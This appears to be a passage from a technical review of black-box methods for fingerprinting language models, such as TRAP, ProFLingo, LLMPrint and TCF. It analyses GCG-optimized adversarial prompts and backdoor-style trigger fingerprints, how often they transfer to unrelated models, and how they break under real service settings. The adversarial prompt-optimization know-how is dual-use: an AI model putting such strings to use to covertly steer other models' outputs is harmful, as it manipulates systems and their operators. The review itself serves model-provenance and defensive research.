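They are zero at a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. If $p^0$ is the question alone, $p^u$ the question with the prefix and $M_0$ the reference model, the *source-model counterfactual margin* is

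$$\Gamma = \min\{\,L_{M_0}(p^u,t),\; -L_{M_0}(p^0,t)\,\}$$

$\Gamma$ is large only if the target is improbable before the owner adds the prefix and probable afterwards. For example, if the prefix raises the target's probability from 2% to 90%, the two numbers are 2.20 and 3.89, and $\Gamma$ is the smaller one, 2.20.

To predict how other models will respond, Wu and colleagues introduce two budgets. The first, $\epsilon_D$, is the most that the target's log-odds may fall between the reference model and a derived model when both receive the prefix. Since the reference model's log-odds are at least $\Gamma$, a derived model within the budget satisfies

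$$L_{M_D}(p^u,t) \ge \Gamma - \epsilon_D$$

The other budget, $\epsilon_I$, limits how far an unrelated model with the prefix may rise above the reference model without it. The reference model's log-odds without the prefix are at most $-\Gamma$, so for an unrelated model within the budget

$$L_{M_I}(p^u,t) \le -\Gamma + \epsilon_I$$

The derived model is certain to be more likely than the unrelated one to give the target if the lower limit for the derived model exceeds the upper limit for the unrelated model:

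$$\Gamma - \epsilon_D > -\Gamma + \epsilon_I \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad 2\Gamma > \epsilon_D + \epsilon_I$$

Wu and colleagues measured both quantities with Qwen3-1.7B Base as the reference model. A budget of 2.97 covered 90% of the combinations of derived model and prompt, and a budget of 3.98 covered 90% of the combinations with unrelated models. The condition becomes $2\Gamma > 6.95$, so $\Gamma$ must exceed about 3.48. In other words, the prefix must raise the target's probability on the reference model from at most 3% to at least 97%. The table shows the limits these budgets give for several margins:

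| $\Gamma$ | Target's probability on the reference model, before and after | Derived model: at least | Unrelated model: at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% → 88% | 27% | 88% |
| 3 | 5% → 95% | 51% | 73% |
| 3.48 | 3% → 97% | 62% | 62% |
| 4 | 2% → 98% | 74% | 50% |
| 5 | 0.7% → 99.3% | 88% | 27% |

The two limits meet at a margin of 3.48, so the condition guarantees a gap only above that value. It is sufficient but not necessary, because most models stay well within their budgets, and derived and unrelated models can differ clearly at much smaller margins.

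The budgets were measured on a sample of models, and one in ten combinations exceeded each of them. A suspect model trained more heavily than those in the sample could exceed them much more often. An owner can't measure the budget for an unknown service, because that would require knowing its token probabilities and its origin. The inequality therefore shows what the test depends on, but it can't prove that a particular suspect will behave as expected.

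### What TCF measured

Wu and colleagues tested four reference models, each against 9 to 16 derived and 8 to 11 unrelated models. They published individual scores for most of these models:

| Reference model | Its own hit rate | Derived models, mean | Unrelated models, mean | Lowest derived | Highest unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B Instruct | 100% | 68% | 10% | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 90% | 67% | 31% | 40% | 35% |
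| Llama-3-8B | 65% | 45% | 29% | 30% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 60% | 43% | 16% | 25% | 20% |

The AUC was 0.9444 for Llama-3-8B and 1 for the other three. But with only 20 prompts, each hit adds 5 percentage points to a model's score. For Qwen3-1.7B Base and Mistral, the lowest-scoring derived model beat the highest-scoring unrelated one by a single prompt, and a different set of prompts could easily have reversed their order. The lowest-scoring Mistral derivative got 25%, the same as random guessing.

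The reference models Llama-3-8B and Mistral gave the target only 65% and 60% of the time, although each would have given it at least 97% of the time if every prompt had met the 3.48 condition. Either many of their prompts had much smaller margins, or the test conditions differed from those under which the owner had measured the margins. In both cases, the separation for these two models is an experimental finding that the theory does not explain.

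Pruning weakened the signal but rarely removed it. A lightly pruned Qwen3-1.7B Base model gave every target answer, and two Mistral models with half their weights removed gave 35% and 40% of them. A Llama-3-8B model pruned by half gave 35%, no more than the highest-scoring unrelated models. The list of derived models contains no ordinary quantized copies, so LLMPrint's results are better evidence on quantization.

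### Merged models

LLMPrint detected 64 of 70 merged models that included Llama-3-8B, or 91.4%. Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the fingerprint survives when a model contains only part of the original. The strength of that evidence depends on which other models were merged in. People often merge models fine-tuned from the same base, because their weights correspond closely. If every model in a merge descends from Llama-3-8B, the merge doesn't dilute the original with unrelated weights.

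TCF's merging experiment has this problem in a clearer form. Wu and colleagues averaged the weights of Qwen3-1.7B Base with those of Qwen3-1.7B in varying proportions:

$$\theta_{\text{merge}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{Base}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{Qwen3-1.7B}}$$

The AUC stayed at 1 throughout. They call Qwen3-1.7B a non-fingerprinted reference checkpoint, but Zhang and colleagues list it as the instruction-tuned version of that base model. A lineage test should therefore give a positive result at every proportion, even when the average contains none of the base model's weights. The experiment confirms that TCF can recognise blends of a model and its descendant, but not how much of a reference model must be present when the rest comes from an unrelated model.

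### A model trained on another model's answers

In *distillation*, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" using the teacher's answers but not its weights. Wu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B as the student of Mistral-7B-v0.3, with three passes over 2,472 of the teacher's answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions. The training data included none of TCF's prompts. The student's agreement with the teacher rose from 49% to 68%, and its accuracy on a separate set of questions rose from 53% to 69%.

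TCF's AUC for the student then rose from 0.31 to 0.88, while none of the rival methods improved. With one student and eight unrelated models, the student went from outscoring the equivalent of two and a half unrelated models to outscoring seven. In a second, smaller run, the AUC also started at 0.31 and ended at 0.88, but fluctuated in between.

The experiment lacks a control. Training on multiple-choice answers from any teacher might make a student more responsive to TCF's prompts. To show that the student picked up something specific to Mistral, the experiment would also need a copy of Llama-2-7B trained on a different model's answers.

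If the effect is real, a model could test positive even if its developer never had Mistral's weights. That result would help an owner whose terms forbid training on its model's outputs, but it would be a false positive in a dispute over copied weights.

### Why a stronger push can backfire

Under the inequality, a larger $\Gamma$ is better only if $\epsilon_I$ stays the same. In practice $\epsilon_I$ can grow too, because the strongest prefixes may also sway unrelated models, so TCF stops its search early. With Qwen3-1.7B Base, Wu and colleagues found the widest gap between derived and unrelated models at an intermediate margin.

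The upper limit for an unrelated model is $-\Gamma + \epsilon_I$. If a stronger prefix raises $\Gamma$ by 1 but $\epsilon_I$ by 1.5, the limit rises by 0.5. This can happen because, once GCG can gain no more from the reference model's quirks, it may lower the loss further with text that would influence any model, such as a hint at the target letter or wording that makes the question harder to understand. Wu and colleagues don't describe a ban on the target letter like TRAP's number filter. One of their example prompts contains a lone "A" among the optimized fragments, although they don't state that prompt's target.

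LLMPrint keeps the margin close to zero, so many individual preferences will flip, and it uses 300 prompts to compensate. TCF needs a margin wide enough to survive fine-tuning, so that 20 prompts can be enough, but not so wide that the prefix works on every model. The two margins aren't on the same scale, because LLMPrint compares two words under one prompt, while TCF compares the target with all other replies, both with and without the prefix.

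Zhang and colleagues go further and favour large margins, but they do not optimize any text. Their method, Stemma, selects ordinary MMLU questions that the reference model consistently gets wrong and discards those on which an unrelated model tends to make the same mistake. A large margin carries less risk here because no search has pushed the model towards the answer. In one comparison, the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as the reference model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 39 of 40 selected questions, while the separately trained Qwen3-1.7B did so on 10. On 40 random questions, the figures were 32 and 21. Across the 770 pairs, Stemma's AUC was 0.967, and building a question set took about four and a half minutes. A good part of TCF's performance may therefore come from the multiple-choice format and the choice of questions. Testing TCF's questions without their prefixes,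 or testing Stemma and TCF on the same models, would show how much the optimized strings add.

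## Checking that other models do not give the answer

A prompt that makes the reference model give the target answer can't identify that model if other models give the same answer. The searches in TRAP, ProFLingo, LLMPrint and TCF don't check for this, because they compute the loss only on the reference model. The owner has to send the finished prompts to other models and count how often they give the target answer.

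### How a prompt can work on the wrong model

Optimized strings can transfer from one model to another. Zou and colleagues, who devised GCG, wanted this and optimized their strings on four models at once so that they would transfer to more models. TRAP optimizes on one model, which should make transfer rarer. But Gubri and colleagues point out that transfer is still possible, so the chance of guessing an $N$-digit number, $10^{-N}$, can't replace a measured false positive rate.

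Jin and colleagues note that a change to a prompt is text, which other models may be able to interpret, whereas the changes that fool an image classifier usually look like noise. For example, their prefix that makes Llama-2-7b say the sun rises in the north contains the letters "elnorte", and "el norte" is Spanish for "the north". The ban on the keyword "north" did not exclude this string. They noticed the fragment "nort" but considered it too weak to mislead other models.

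Hu and colleagues tested fully readable prompts by replacing LLMPrint's optimized suffixes with a plain instruction to choose between the two words and prefer one of them. With Llama-3-8B as the reference model, this version detected 1.1% of the further-trained models and none of the quantized ones. This is probably because unrelated models follow such an instruction about as well as derived models do, so following it is not evidence of a model's origin.

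### TRAP on ten models

Gubri and colleagues sent each set of 100 suffixes to ten chat models, ten times per suffix. The table shows how often each model gave the three-digit target answers:

| Model tested | Suffixes for Vicuna-7B | Suffixes for Guanaco-7B | Suffixes for Llama-2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | reference | 0% | 1.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| Guanaco-7B | 4.0% | reference | 2.1% |
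| Guanaco-13B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 0% | 0% | reference |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.3% | 0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With longer targets, almost every rate was zero. The suffixes for Llama-2-7B-chat with four-digit targets worked 1.0% of the time on Guanaco-7B and 0.1% on Claude 2.1. The suffixes for Vicuna-7B with five-digit targets worked 0.1% of the time on Claude 2.1.

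The 27,000 replies behind this table contained about 94 matches, 61 of them from Guanaco-7B. There would have been about 27 if the other models had chosen three-digit numbers evenly. The models most at risk of matching were Guanaco-7B and the two Vicuna models, which use the same tokenizer as the reference models. The GPT and Claude models split the suffixes into different tokens, and their match rates never exceeded 0.5%.

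Averaging across models hides this concentration. The paper's headline false positive rates for three digits are 0.83% for Llama-2-7B-chat, 0.81% for Guanaco-7B and 0.10% for Vicuna-7B. The Llama figure matches the average over the five other open models, excluding GPT and Claude. The Guanaco and Vicuna figures match such averages only if they are exchanged, so the paper probably swapped them. When there were no hits, the paper reports the rate as 0.10%, the chance of guessing a three-digit number. An owner of Vicuna-7B who relied on the published 0.10% would underestimate the risk from Guanaco-7B by a factor of 40.

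The errors may also come from only a few prompts. Three of the error rates are exactly 1.0%, which would happen if one suffix produced the target answer in all ten replies and the other 99 never did. An owner who used that suffix would get a match from the wrong model every time. They could catch the mistake by testing each suffix separately on the comparison models, but not by repeating the prompt.

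### What the number filter prevents

To measure the effect of TRAP's number filter, Gubri and colleagues repeated the four-digit experiment with weaker filters. The table shows the average false positive rates for each reference model:

| Filter | Llama-2-7B-chat | Guanaco-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82% | 0.96% | 0.83% |
| Only digits banned | 1.35% | 0.62% | 1.41% |
| Full filter | 0.13% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

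Without a filter, other models gave Llama-2-7B-chat's target answers 382 times as often as expected from guessing. The full filter reduced this to 13 times as often. For Vicuna-7B, other models gave the targets more often when only digits were banned than when nothing was, perhaps because the search produced number words instead. But the difference is about 50 replies, and a single readable suffix that worked on five models could produce that many.

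The filter needs adapting to each tokenizer. Gubri and colleagues compiled their list of excluded tokens for Llama 2, whose tokenizer has a token for each digit but none for longer numbers. Llama 3's tokenizer also has tokens for two- and three-digit numbers. If the owner doesn't exclude these tokens, a single swap can put most of a four-digit target into the suffix.

### ProFLingo on unrelated models

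ProFLingo's false positives are also rare. Jin and colleagues tried their prompts for Llama-2-7b and Mistral-7B-v0.1 on eight unrelated models each, among them Phi-2, Gemma-7b-it and GPT-3.5. None gave the target answer to more than two of the 50 prompts. For Llama-2-7b, they also built prompts with plain GCG and with ARCA, an older search method:

| Models tested | ProFLingo | Plain GCG | ARCA |
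|---|---|---|---|
| Eight derived models | 18–58% | 20–68% | 16–52% |
| Eight unrelated models | 0–4% | 4–16% | 0–10% |
| CodeLlama-7b-Instruct | 6% | 6% | 2% |
| Llama-2-13b | 10% | 34% | 18% |

All three methods have an AUC of 1 because every derived model scored higher than every unrelated one, but the margins are very different. With ProFLingo, the lowest-scoring derived model gave nine target answers and the highest-scoring unrelated model gave two. With GCG, the figures were ten and eight, so a slightly different set of questions could have reversed the order.

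The comparison doesn't show which part of ProFLingo makes its prompts more specific. ProFLingo's search uses only word fragments, bans the keyword and swaps tokens differently, and Jin and colleagues did not test these changes separately.

### Models from the same developer

Jin and colleagues call the models in the last two rows of the table same-family models. They include CodeLlama because Meta trained it on more than 500 billion tokens, compared with about 300 billion for all of GPT-3's training. But Meta started from Llama 2's weights, so a lineage test should count CodeLlama as a derived model, as Wang and colleagues do. By that standard, its 6% is a missed match.

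The most troubling result is that Mistral-7B-v0.2 gave the target answer to 70% of the prompts optimized for Mistral-7B-v0.1, while the eight models derived from v0.1 did so for between 14% and 32%. Any minimum hit rate low enough to accept those eight would also accept v0.2. Jin and colleagues reply that this does not affect the method's usefulness, because only the owner of the original model can train such a similar one.

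An outsider is unlikely to produce such a model by chance, since no unrelated model scored above 4%, but anyone can fine-tune either version once the developer has published both. Suppose a company fine-tunes v0.2, and a third of the prompts that worked before still work afterwards. Its model would score 23%, in the middle of the range for real descendants of v0.1. If the two versions had different licences, the owner might accuse the company of breaking terms that didn't apply to it.

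A public model can also be mistaken for a leaked private model from the same family. Jin and colleagues mention developers that publish one model and keep a better one private, as Google does with Gemma and Gemini. If prompts for the private model also worked on the public one, a high hit rate would not show that the private model had leaked.

However, v0.2 may not be a separately trained model. Jin and colleagues attribute its score to similar training, structure or data, but they do not explain how they know that Mistral didn't build it from v0.1. A score of 70% would be unsurprising if v0.2 were a further-trained v0.1. Both sets of weights are public, so comparing them directly could probably show whether it is. If v0.2 descends from v0.1, the result is a correct detection. The clearest evidence about separately trained relatives would then come from Llama-2-13b, which is too large to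 be a fine-tuned copy of the 7B model and scored only 10%.

Sharing a developer is not enough to cause false positives. Wu and colleagues tested prompts made for two Qwen3-1.7B models on Qwen2.5-7B, an earlier model from the same developer. TRAP's prompts never worked on it, and ProFLingo's worked at most 2% of the time. TCF's success rate was 0% with prompts for one reference model and 30% with prompts for the other, no higher than on models from other developers.

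Wu and colleagues did not include the harder cases, such as Mistral-7B-v0.2 as a non-match for v0.3. Their list of models derived from v0.3 may even contain one that is only a relative, Clinical-BR-Mistral-7B-v0.2, whose name suggests that it comes from v0.2. This model had the lowest TCF score in the group.

An owner can test the prompts on its other models and discard any prompts that also work there. For Mistral-7B-v0.1, this would remove 35 of ProFLingo's 50 prompts. The remaining 15 might be poor at recognising fine-tuned copies, because a prompt that fails on such a close relative may depend on details that fine-tuning also changes.

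### Why a later test found so many false positives for TRAP

When Hu and colleagues used TRAP as a baseline, it flagged at least half of the unrelated models. They reported separate rates for their collections of further-trained and quantized models:

| Reference model | Further-trained unrelated models flagged | Quantized unrelated models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 50.0% | 59.4% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 56.9% | 63.3% |

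These figures are not comparable with Gubri and colleagues' rates of less than 1%, which are the share of replies that contained the target. Hu and colleagues instead measured the share of models that the test flagged. That share depends on how many matching replies it takes to flag a model, which Hu and colleagues do not state, although they do specify three-digit targets and TRAP's default settings.

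A rule that flags a model after a single match would explain the gap. With 100 suffixes and ten replies to each, a model that chose three-digit numbers evenly would match at least once with probability

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

Gubri and colleagues' own data would give similar results under this rule. Five of the nine other models (56%) gave at least one of Llama-2-7B-chat's three-digit targets. Across all three reference models, the share is 10 out of 27 (37%), and it falls to 2 out of 27 with four-digit targets. If the rule had required matches in at least 5% of replies, it would have flagged none of these models.

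With Llama 3 as the reference model, other models may give the target for a second reason. When Wu and colleagues reran TRAP with Llama-3-8B, six of nine unrelated models gave the target in 20% to 56% of replies, which is far too often for guessing. With their other three reference models, no unrelated model ever gave the target.

Llama 3 is also the only one of these reference models whose tokenizer has multi-digit tokens, so its suffixes may contain parts of the target that the filter missed. This would help explain why five of the six affected models are base models, which often repeat text from the prompt, and why the three models that never matched are all chat models. Reading the suffixes would show whether they contain the numbers. Leaked parts of the target cannot explain the result for Mistral-7B-v0.3, where a single-match rule is the more likely cause.

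### When competitors run the test

The broadest comparison of prompt-based methods is Wu and colleagues' lineage test. The table breaks its average AUCs down by reference model:

| Reference model | TCF | ZeroPrint | ProFLingo | TRAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B Instruct | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.929 |
| Qwen3-1.7B Base | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.923 | 0.885 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.944 | 0.789 | 0.824 | 0.759 |
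| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 1.000 | 0.891 | 0.825 | 0.600 |
| Average | 0.986 | 0.913 | 0.888 | 0.793 |

Each AUC uses only 8 to 11 unrelated models, so one unusual model can change it noticeably. More seriously, some of the rival prompts barely worked on their own reference models. ProFLingo's hit rates on those models were 20%, 48%, 52% and 66%, in the order of the table, whereas Jin and colleagues measured 92% to 98% on Llama-2-7b under six templates. Prompts that seldom work on the reference model are unlikely to work on its descendants.

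When Wu and colleagues reran ProFLingo, two unrelated models reached 16%, four times the original maximum. This may be partly because the rerun used a smaller search and scored replies by keyword instead of having a person judge them.

Except with Llama 3, TRAP scored low only because it did not match fine-tuned models to the reference model, which is correct behavior for an identity test. With Mistral-7B-v0.3, 15 of the 16 derived models never gave the target answer. The reference model itself gave it only 25% of the time, so the search had also produced weak suffixes.

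TRAP did much better when the task was to recognise the reference model itself. Wu and colleagues queried Llama-3-8B-instruct and three unrelated models through OpenRouter, a commercial service that gives access to many models:

| Method | Score on the reference model | Scores on the unrelated models |
|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 45% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| TCF | 29% | 0%, 6%, 12% |
| ProFLingo | 10% | 0%, 0%, 10% |
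| ZeroPrint (similarity) | 0.483 | 0.476, 0.490, 0.538 |

TRAP and TCF both have an AUC of 1 here, but TRAP has the wider gap. The comparison includes only three unrelated models, so it is more useful as an illustration than as a ranking of the methods.

*Reading Between the Lines*, by ZeroPrint's developers, compares ZeroPrint with TRAP on LeafBench, a collection of 149 models built from seven base models, using at most 200 queries per model. ZeroPrint's AUC was 0.720 ± 0.013 and TRAP's was 0.712 ± 0.027, so the difference is smaller than the stated uncertainty of either figure. ZeroPrint had a clearer lead at a false positive rate of 1%, where it recognised 36.6% of the true matches. TRAP recognised 22.7%, the lowest share of the five black-box methods tested. The comparison did not include ProFLingo.

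ZeroPrint had a much higher AUC in a competitor's test (0.913) than in its own developers' test (0.720). The difference is as large as the gap between first and last place in Wu and colleagues' table. LeafBench is probably harder because it includes models that run under different system prompts, with retrieved documents or under attack. We can learn little about a method from its AUC unless we know which models the testers used.

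Developers of rival methods ran all these tests, and each time their own method came first, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' test of Stemma against LLMPrint. This can happen without bad faith, because developers know how to get the best out of their own method, tend to run others at default or reduced settings, and choose a task that theirs was built for. The reruns are useful for finding weaknesses such as TRAP's Llama 3 suffixes, but not for ranking the methods reliably.

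### Ruling out the tokenizer

A test can appear specific to a model when it is only specific to a tokenizer. Suppose "cherry" is a single token for the reference model, but an unrelated model splits it into "ch" and "erry". The first token of the unrelated model's reply can never be "cherry", so LLMPrint would find a difference even if both models strongly preferred that word. The method would then correctly reject models with other tokenizers but might fail to reject an unrelated model with the same tokenizer as the reference model.

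Hu and colleagues tested this by using only words that are single tokens for both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. The results from text alone hardly changed:

| Reference model and type of derived model | Detected with the usual words | Detected with shared words | False positives with shared words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, further-trained | 94.4% | 94.4% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B, quantized | 83.3% | 87.5% | 0% |
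| Mistral-7B-v0.3, further-trained | 89.3% | 88.3% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3, quantized | 98.4% | 96.9% | 0.6% |

This is good evidence that LLMPrint doesn't depend on how models split the answer words, but it doesn't show whether the way they split the suffix matters. Mistral splits a 20-token suffix optimized for Llama 3 into a different sequence of tokens, and this alone could disrupt the suffix's effect. A stricter control would use unrelated models that share the reference model's whole tokenizer.

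The main LLMPrint experiment includes something close to this control. One of its reference models is a DeepSeek model built on Qwen2.5, which uses nearly the same tokenizer as Qwen3-8B. When Qwen3-8B was the reference model, the unrelated models included 102 further-trained versions of the DeepSeek model, and LLMPrint flagged about six unrelated models in total. Even if all six came from the DeepSeek group, the false positive rate within that group would be about 6%, which is low but well above the reported average of 1.5%.

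### Assembling the comparison models

The models that are easiest to find are often poor choices for comparison. Hu and colleagues set LLMPrint's threshold with 13 unrelated models, including GPT-2, DistilGPT2, OPT-350M and Bloom-560M. These are small, old models that a company is unlikely to run behind a chat service today, and the 13 include no Llama or Mistral model. Testing on them gives little information about the false positives that a close relative or a capable recent model might produce.

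The number of models matters too. If none of nine randomly chosen unrelated models produces a false positive, the true rate among such models could still be as high as 28%, at 95% confidence. Bringing that limit below 5% takes about 59 models without a false positive. Ten fine-tuned copies of one base model add much less information than ten independently trained models. An owner could assemble a set as follows:

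1. **Include relatives.** Begin with the developer's other releases, especially the versions just before and after the reference model and other sizes of it. Add copies of these that other people have fine-tuned. An identity test also needs fine-tuned copies of the reference model itself, since they count as non-matches.
2. **Match the tokenizer.** Add independently trained models that split text in the same way. For Llama 2, one example is TinyLlama, a small model whose developers trained it from scratch with Llama 2's tokenizer.
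3. **Match size and date.** Add models that the suspect service could plausibly be running. Newer and larger models may be better at reading hints in a garbled string. Include base models as well as chat models, because the Llama 3 suffixes misled mainly the former.
4. **Check each model's origin.** A name can conceal a shared ancestor. Starling-LM-7B-alpha, for instance, descends from Mistral-7B-v0.1 through OpenChat 3.5, so counting it as unrelated would turn a correct match into a false positive.
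5. **Divide the models into two groups.** Use one group to discard prompts that work on the wrong model, as RoFL does. The remaining prompts will look perfect on that group, so measure false positives only on the other. Keep all versions of one base model in the same group. The same division is necessary if the search itself penalises target answers from other models, an extension that Gubri and colleagues propose.
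6. **Send the question without the string as well.** If a comparison model gives the target answer anyway, the prompt is a poor choice even if the string has no effect on that model.
7. **Keep the result for every prompt and model.** Report the highest hit rate among the unrelated models alongside the average, and list the relatives separately.

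## Querying a live service under unknown settings

Testing prompts on other models guards against false accusations, but a prompt can also fail on the right model when the settings differ from those the owner tested. A live service adds its own system prompt and template, uses its own sampling settings and sometimes edits the question before the model receives it. Operators make these choices for ordinary reasons, but any of them can stop the model from giving the target answer.

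### System prompts

Gubri and colleagues tested TRAP on Llama-2-7B-chat with four-digit targets under nine system prompts. They had already used seven of these to record which "random" number Llama-2-13B-chat gave most often, and the other two set up a tax assistant and a hiking guide. TRAP identified the model fairly well under some of the prompts but was not robust to others.

The paper's text doesn't name the system prompts that broke the match, but the wording of the prompts suggests two likely causes. Some prompts restrict the topic. Under the tax prompt, the model should answer anything unrelated with "I can only help with any tax-related questions you may have", so a model that follows its instructions won't produce any digits. Other prompts change how a reply begins. Under the hiking guide prompt, the model should introduce itself and ask where the user is, but the search optimized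 the suffix for a reply that starts by agreeing to supply a random string.

Topic restrictions can also come from a separate filter in front of the model. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, checked the questions of three other fingerprinting methods with an off-topic filter from OpenAI's Guardrails toolkit, for 18 assistants with jobs such as pet care and event planning. All three methods send the same questions to every service:

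| Method | Questions rejected as off-topic |
|---|---|
| LLMmap | 133 of 144 |
| MET | 399 of 450 |
| ZeroPrint | 112 of 180 |
| AdaptPrint, with questions written for each assistant | 3 of 54 |

None of these methods uses optimized prompts, but TRAP's optimized prompts, which request four random digits, are no more relevant to pet care than ZeroPrint's coding questions. The last row suggests a remedy for ProFLingo and TCF, which can start from almost any question with a clear answer: an owner who suspects a medical chatbot could optimize strings for medical questions. TRAP is harder to adapt because its request has to leave the answer open.

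Li and colleagues also measured how often each method picked the right model from a list of candidates. ZeroPrint succeeded 48.1% of the time when its reference data came from a single general system prompt, and 78.2% when the data came from many different ones. The second test was easier because it had 12 candidates instead of 27. But the shorter list raised AdaptPrint's accuracy only from 80.6% to 87.0%, so most of ZeroPrint's gain probably came from the variety of system prompts. An owner of TRAP suffixes can use this variety with little extra work by testing each finished suffix under a range of system prompts and keeping the suffixes that still work.

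### Prompt templates

Jin and colleagues put their prompts for Llama-2-7b into six templates. The ProFLingo and plain GCG searches had used versions of the first two templates in the table, and the ARCA search had used only the first. The table shows the hit rates on the unmodified model:

| Template | ProFLingo | Plain GCG | ARCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastChat zero-shot | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Alpaca | 98% | 90% | 64% |
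| The template used for their own fine-tuning | 96% | 96% | 70% |
| ChatGPT | 92% | 92% | 54% |
| Tigerbot | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| Dolly V2 | 92% | 90% | 66% |

ARCA's prompts lost up to 40 percentage points when the template changed, while those from plain GCG and ProFLingo stayed at 90% or higher. GCG did nearly as well as ProFLingo, so using a second template during the search is a more likely explanation than anything particular to ProFLingo's method. The comparison doesn't prove this, because ARCA is also a different algorithm, and Jin and colleagues did not run GCG or ProFLingo with only one template.

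This is a fairly mild test, because templates of this kind don't include instructions to stay on one subject or take on a character. ProFLingo's 92% therefore doesn't predict its result on a service with a long, specialised system prompt.

### Sampling

The temperature setting matters because a high temperature gives wrong tokens a better chance. Wu and colleagues derive a formula for a simplified case in which the service samples only from $K$ permitted answers. If the target's logit exceeds that of every other permitted answer by at least $m$, then at temperature $T$

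$$\Pr(\text{target}) \ge \frac{1}{1+(K-1)\,e^{-m/T}}$$

For TCF's four letters, $K$ is 4. The same reasoning applies to each digit of a TRAP target with $K = 10$, but every digit has to be right. With a lead of $m = 5$, the formula gives these minimum chances of a hit:

| Temperature | One letter out of four | Four digits in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 99.9% | 99% |
| 1 | 98% | 79% |
| 2 | 80% | 11% |

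Longer targets are therefore much more sensitive to temperature. A real service can also sample a token outside the permitted set, which the formula leaves out.

Gubri and colleagues varied the temperature from 0 to 2, using Llama-2-7B-chat and four-digit target answers. At temperatures below 1, the model gave the target at least 81% of the time, and 95.2% of the time at its default of 0.6. At a temperature of 2, the model gave no valid four-digit number in 35.2% of replies. An operator is unlikely to choose that setting, because it would also damage the service's other answers.

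The TRAP experiments also varied *top-p*, a setting that limits sampling to the most probable tokens. The service ranks the tokens by probability and keeps just enough of them to reach a total of $p$. The hit rate never fell below 90%. This makes sense because if the right digit has a 95% chance and $p$ is 0.9, that digit is the only token left to sample.

For TCF, Wu and colleagues report AUCs instead of hit rates. With prompts for Qwen3-1.7B Base, the AUC stayed above 0.91 at every temperature tested and was nearly perfect at every top-p setting. These figures can't be compared directly with TRAP's, because an AUC can stay high while the hit rate on the true model falls, as long as that model still scores above the unrelated ones.

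Many programming interfaces let the user choose the temperature, and a tester who has that option should set it at or near zero. Chat pages usually don't offer this option, so the tester has to allow for a lower hit rate there.

### Services that alter the question

Gubri and colleagues assumed that the user's message reaches the model unmodified, so they did not test changes to it. But a service might strip out unusual symbols, correct spelling, translate the message or have another model rewrite it.

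Xu, Han and Xing (2025), in *EverTracer*, randomly deleted characters from ProFLingo's prompts for Llama 2 and repeated each test ten times. The hit rate fell from 100% to 26% with 5% of the characters deleted, and to 12% with 10% deleted. ProFLingo's sunrise prompt has about 180 characters, so a 5% deletion removes only about nine. Each missing letter can also change how the tokenizer splits the text around it.

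The backdoor method Instructional Fingerprinting was much less sensitive, with hit rates of 95% and 75%. Xu and colleagues suggest that many of the deletions fall in the dialogue text around its trigger instead of in the trigger itself. Random deletion is probably harsher than any cleanup a service does on its input. But a service that removes only brackets and backslashes could still ruin many TRAP suffixes, because they contain so many of these characters.

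Paraphrasing also weakened every method that Wu and colleagues tested. They had three small models (0.5 to 2 billion parameters) reword the prompts, and TCF kept the highest AUC with all three. Small models may well copy parts of a string they can't interpret, so a more capable model that replaced the gibberish with a clean question could weaken the methods more.

### Services that use several models

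Some services send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. If only half of the test prompts reach the reference model, a set with a 95% hit rate scores about 48%, even if everything else is ideal. The result can be worse if the service routes by type of question. Questions like one about the sunrise might always go to the cheap model, and ProFLingo would then never test the expensive one.

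Li and colleagues' method assumes that one model answers throughout a test, which they list as a limitation. They expect two consecutive questions on the same topic to usually reach the same model. For an optimized prompt, the equivalent precaution is to build it around the kind of question the suspected model would normally handle.

### Models that reason before answering

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, often without showing it to the user. This is awkward for optimized prompts, because the searches make the target likely at the start of the reply. If the model first writes some reasoning $r$, the chance of the target answer $t$ after prompt $c$ becomes

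$$p(t \mid c) = \sum_r p(r \mid c)\; p(t \mid c, r)$$

The search raised the probability of $t$ directly after $c$, but it did not optimise for reasoning that leads to $t$. By the time the model answers, it may have written hundreds of tokens that influence the answer more than the gibberish does. For example, a model that reasons about where the sun rises can easily reach the correct answer, east. Cherepanova and Zou's finding that GCG rarely controls long outputs is consistent with this.

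Jin and colleagues met an early form of this problem. ProFLingo puts the words "simply answer:" between the string and the question, and counts a reply only if it gives the target answer straight away. Two of the derived models, Orca-2-7b and Mistral-7B-OpenOrca, had learned to explain their reasoning step by step, so Jin and colleagues added an instruction after the question to give only the answer, without reasoning or explanation. The hit rates were then 36% and 28%, similar to those of other derived models. The strings therefore still worked with several extra sentences after the question, but this result doesn't show whether they work when the model does reason.

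A model in the TCF experiments comes closer to the present situation. Demeter-LongCoT is a version of Qwen3-1.7B that its developer fine-tuned on long chains of reasoning. Wu and colleagues measured these hit rates:

| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Demeter-LongCoT |
|---|---|---|
| TCF | 100% | 90% |
| ProFLingo | 20% | 24% |
| TRAP | 92% | 11% |

TRAP's score usually falls this far after fine-tuning. Only two of the other eight derived models scored higher than 11%, so there is no sign that the reasoning style lowered the score further. TCF's 90% is encouraging, but its prompts end with an instruction to answer with one letter, which may have discouraged the model from reasoning at length. To isolate the effect of reasoning, a tester would have to run the same model with reasoning switched on and off.

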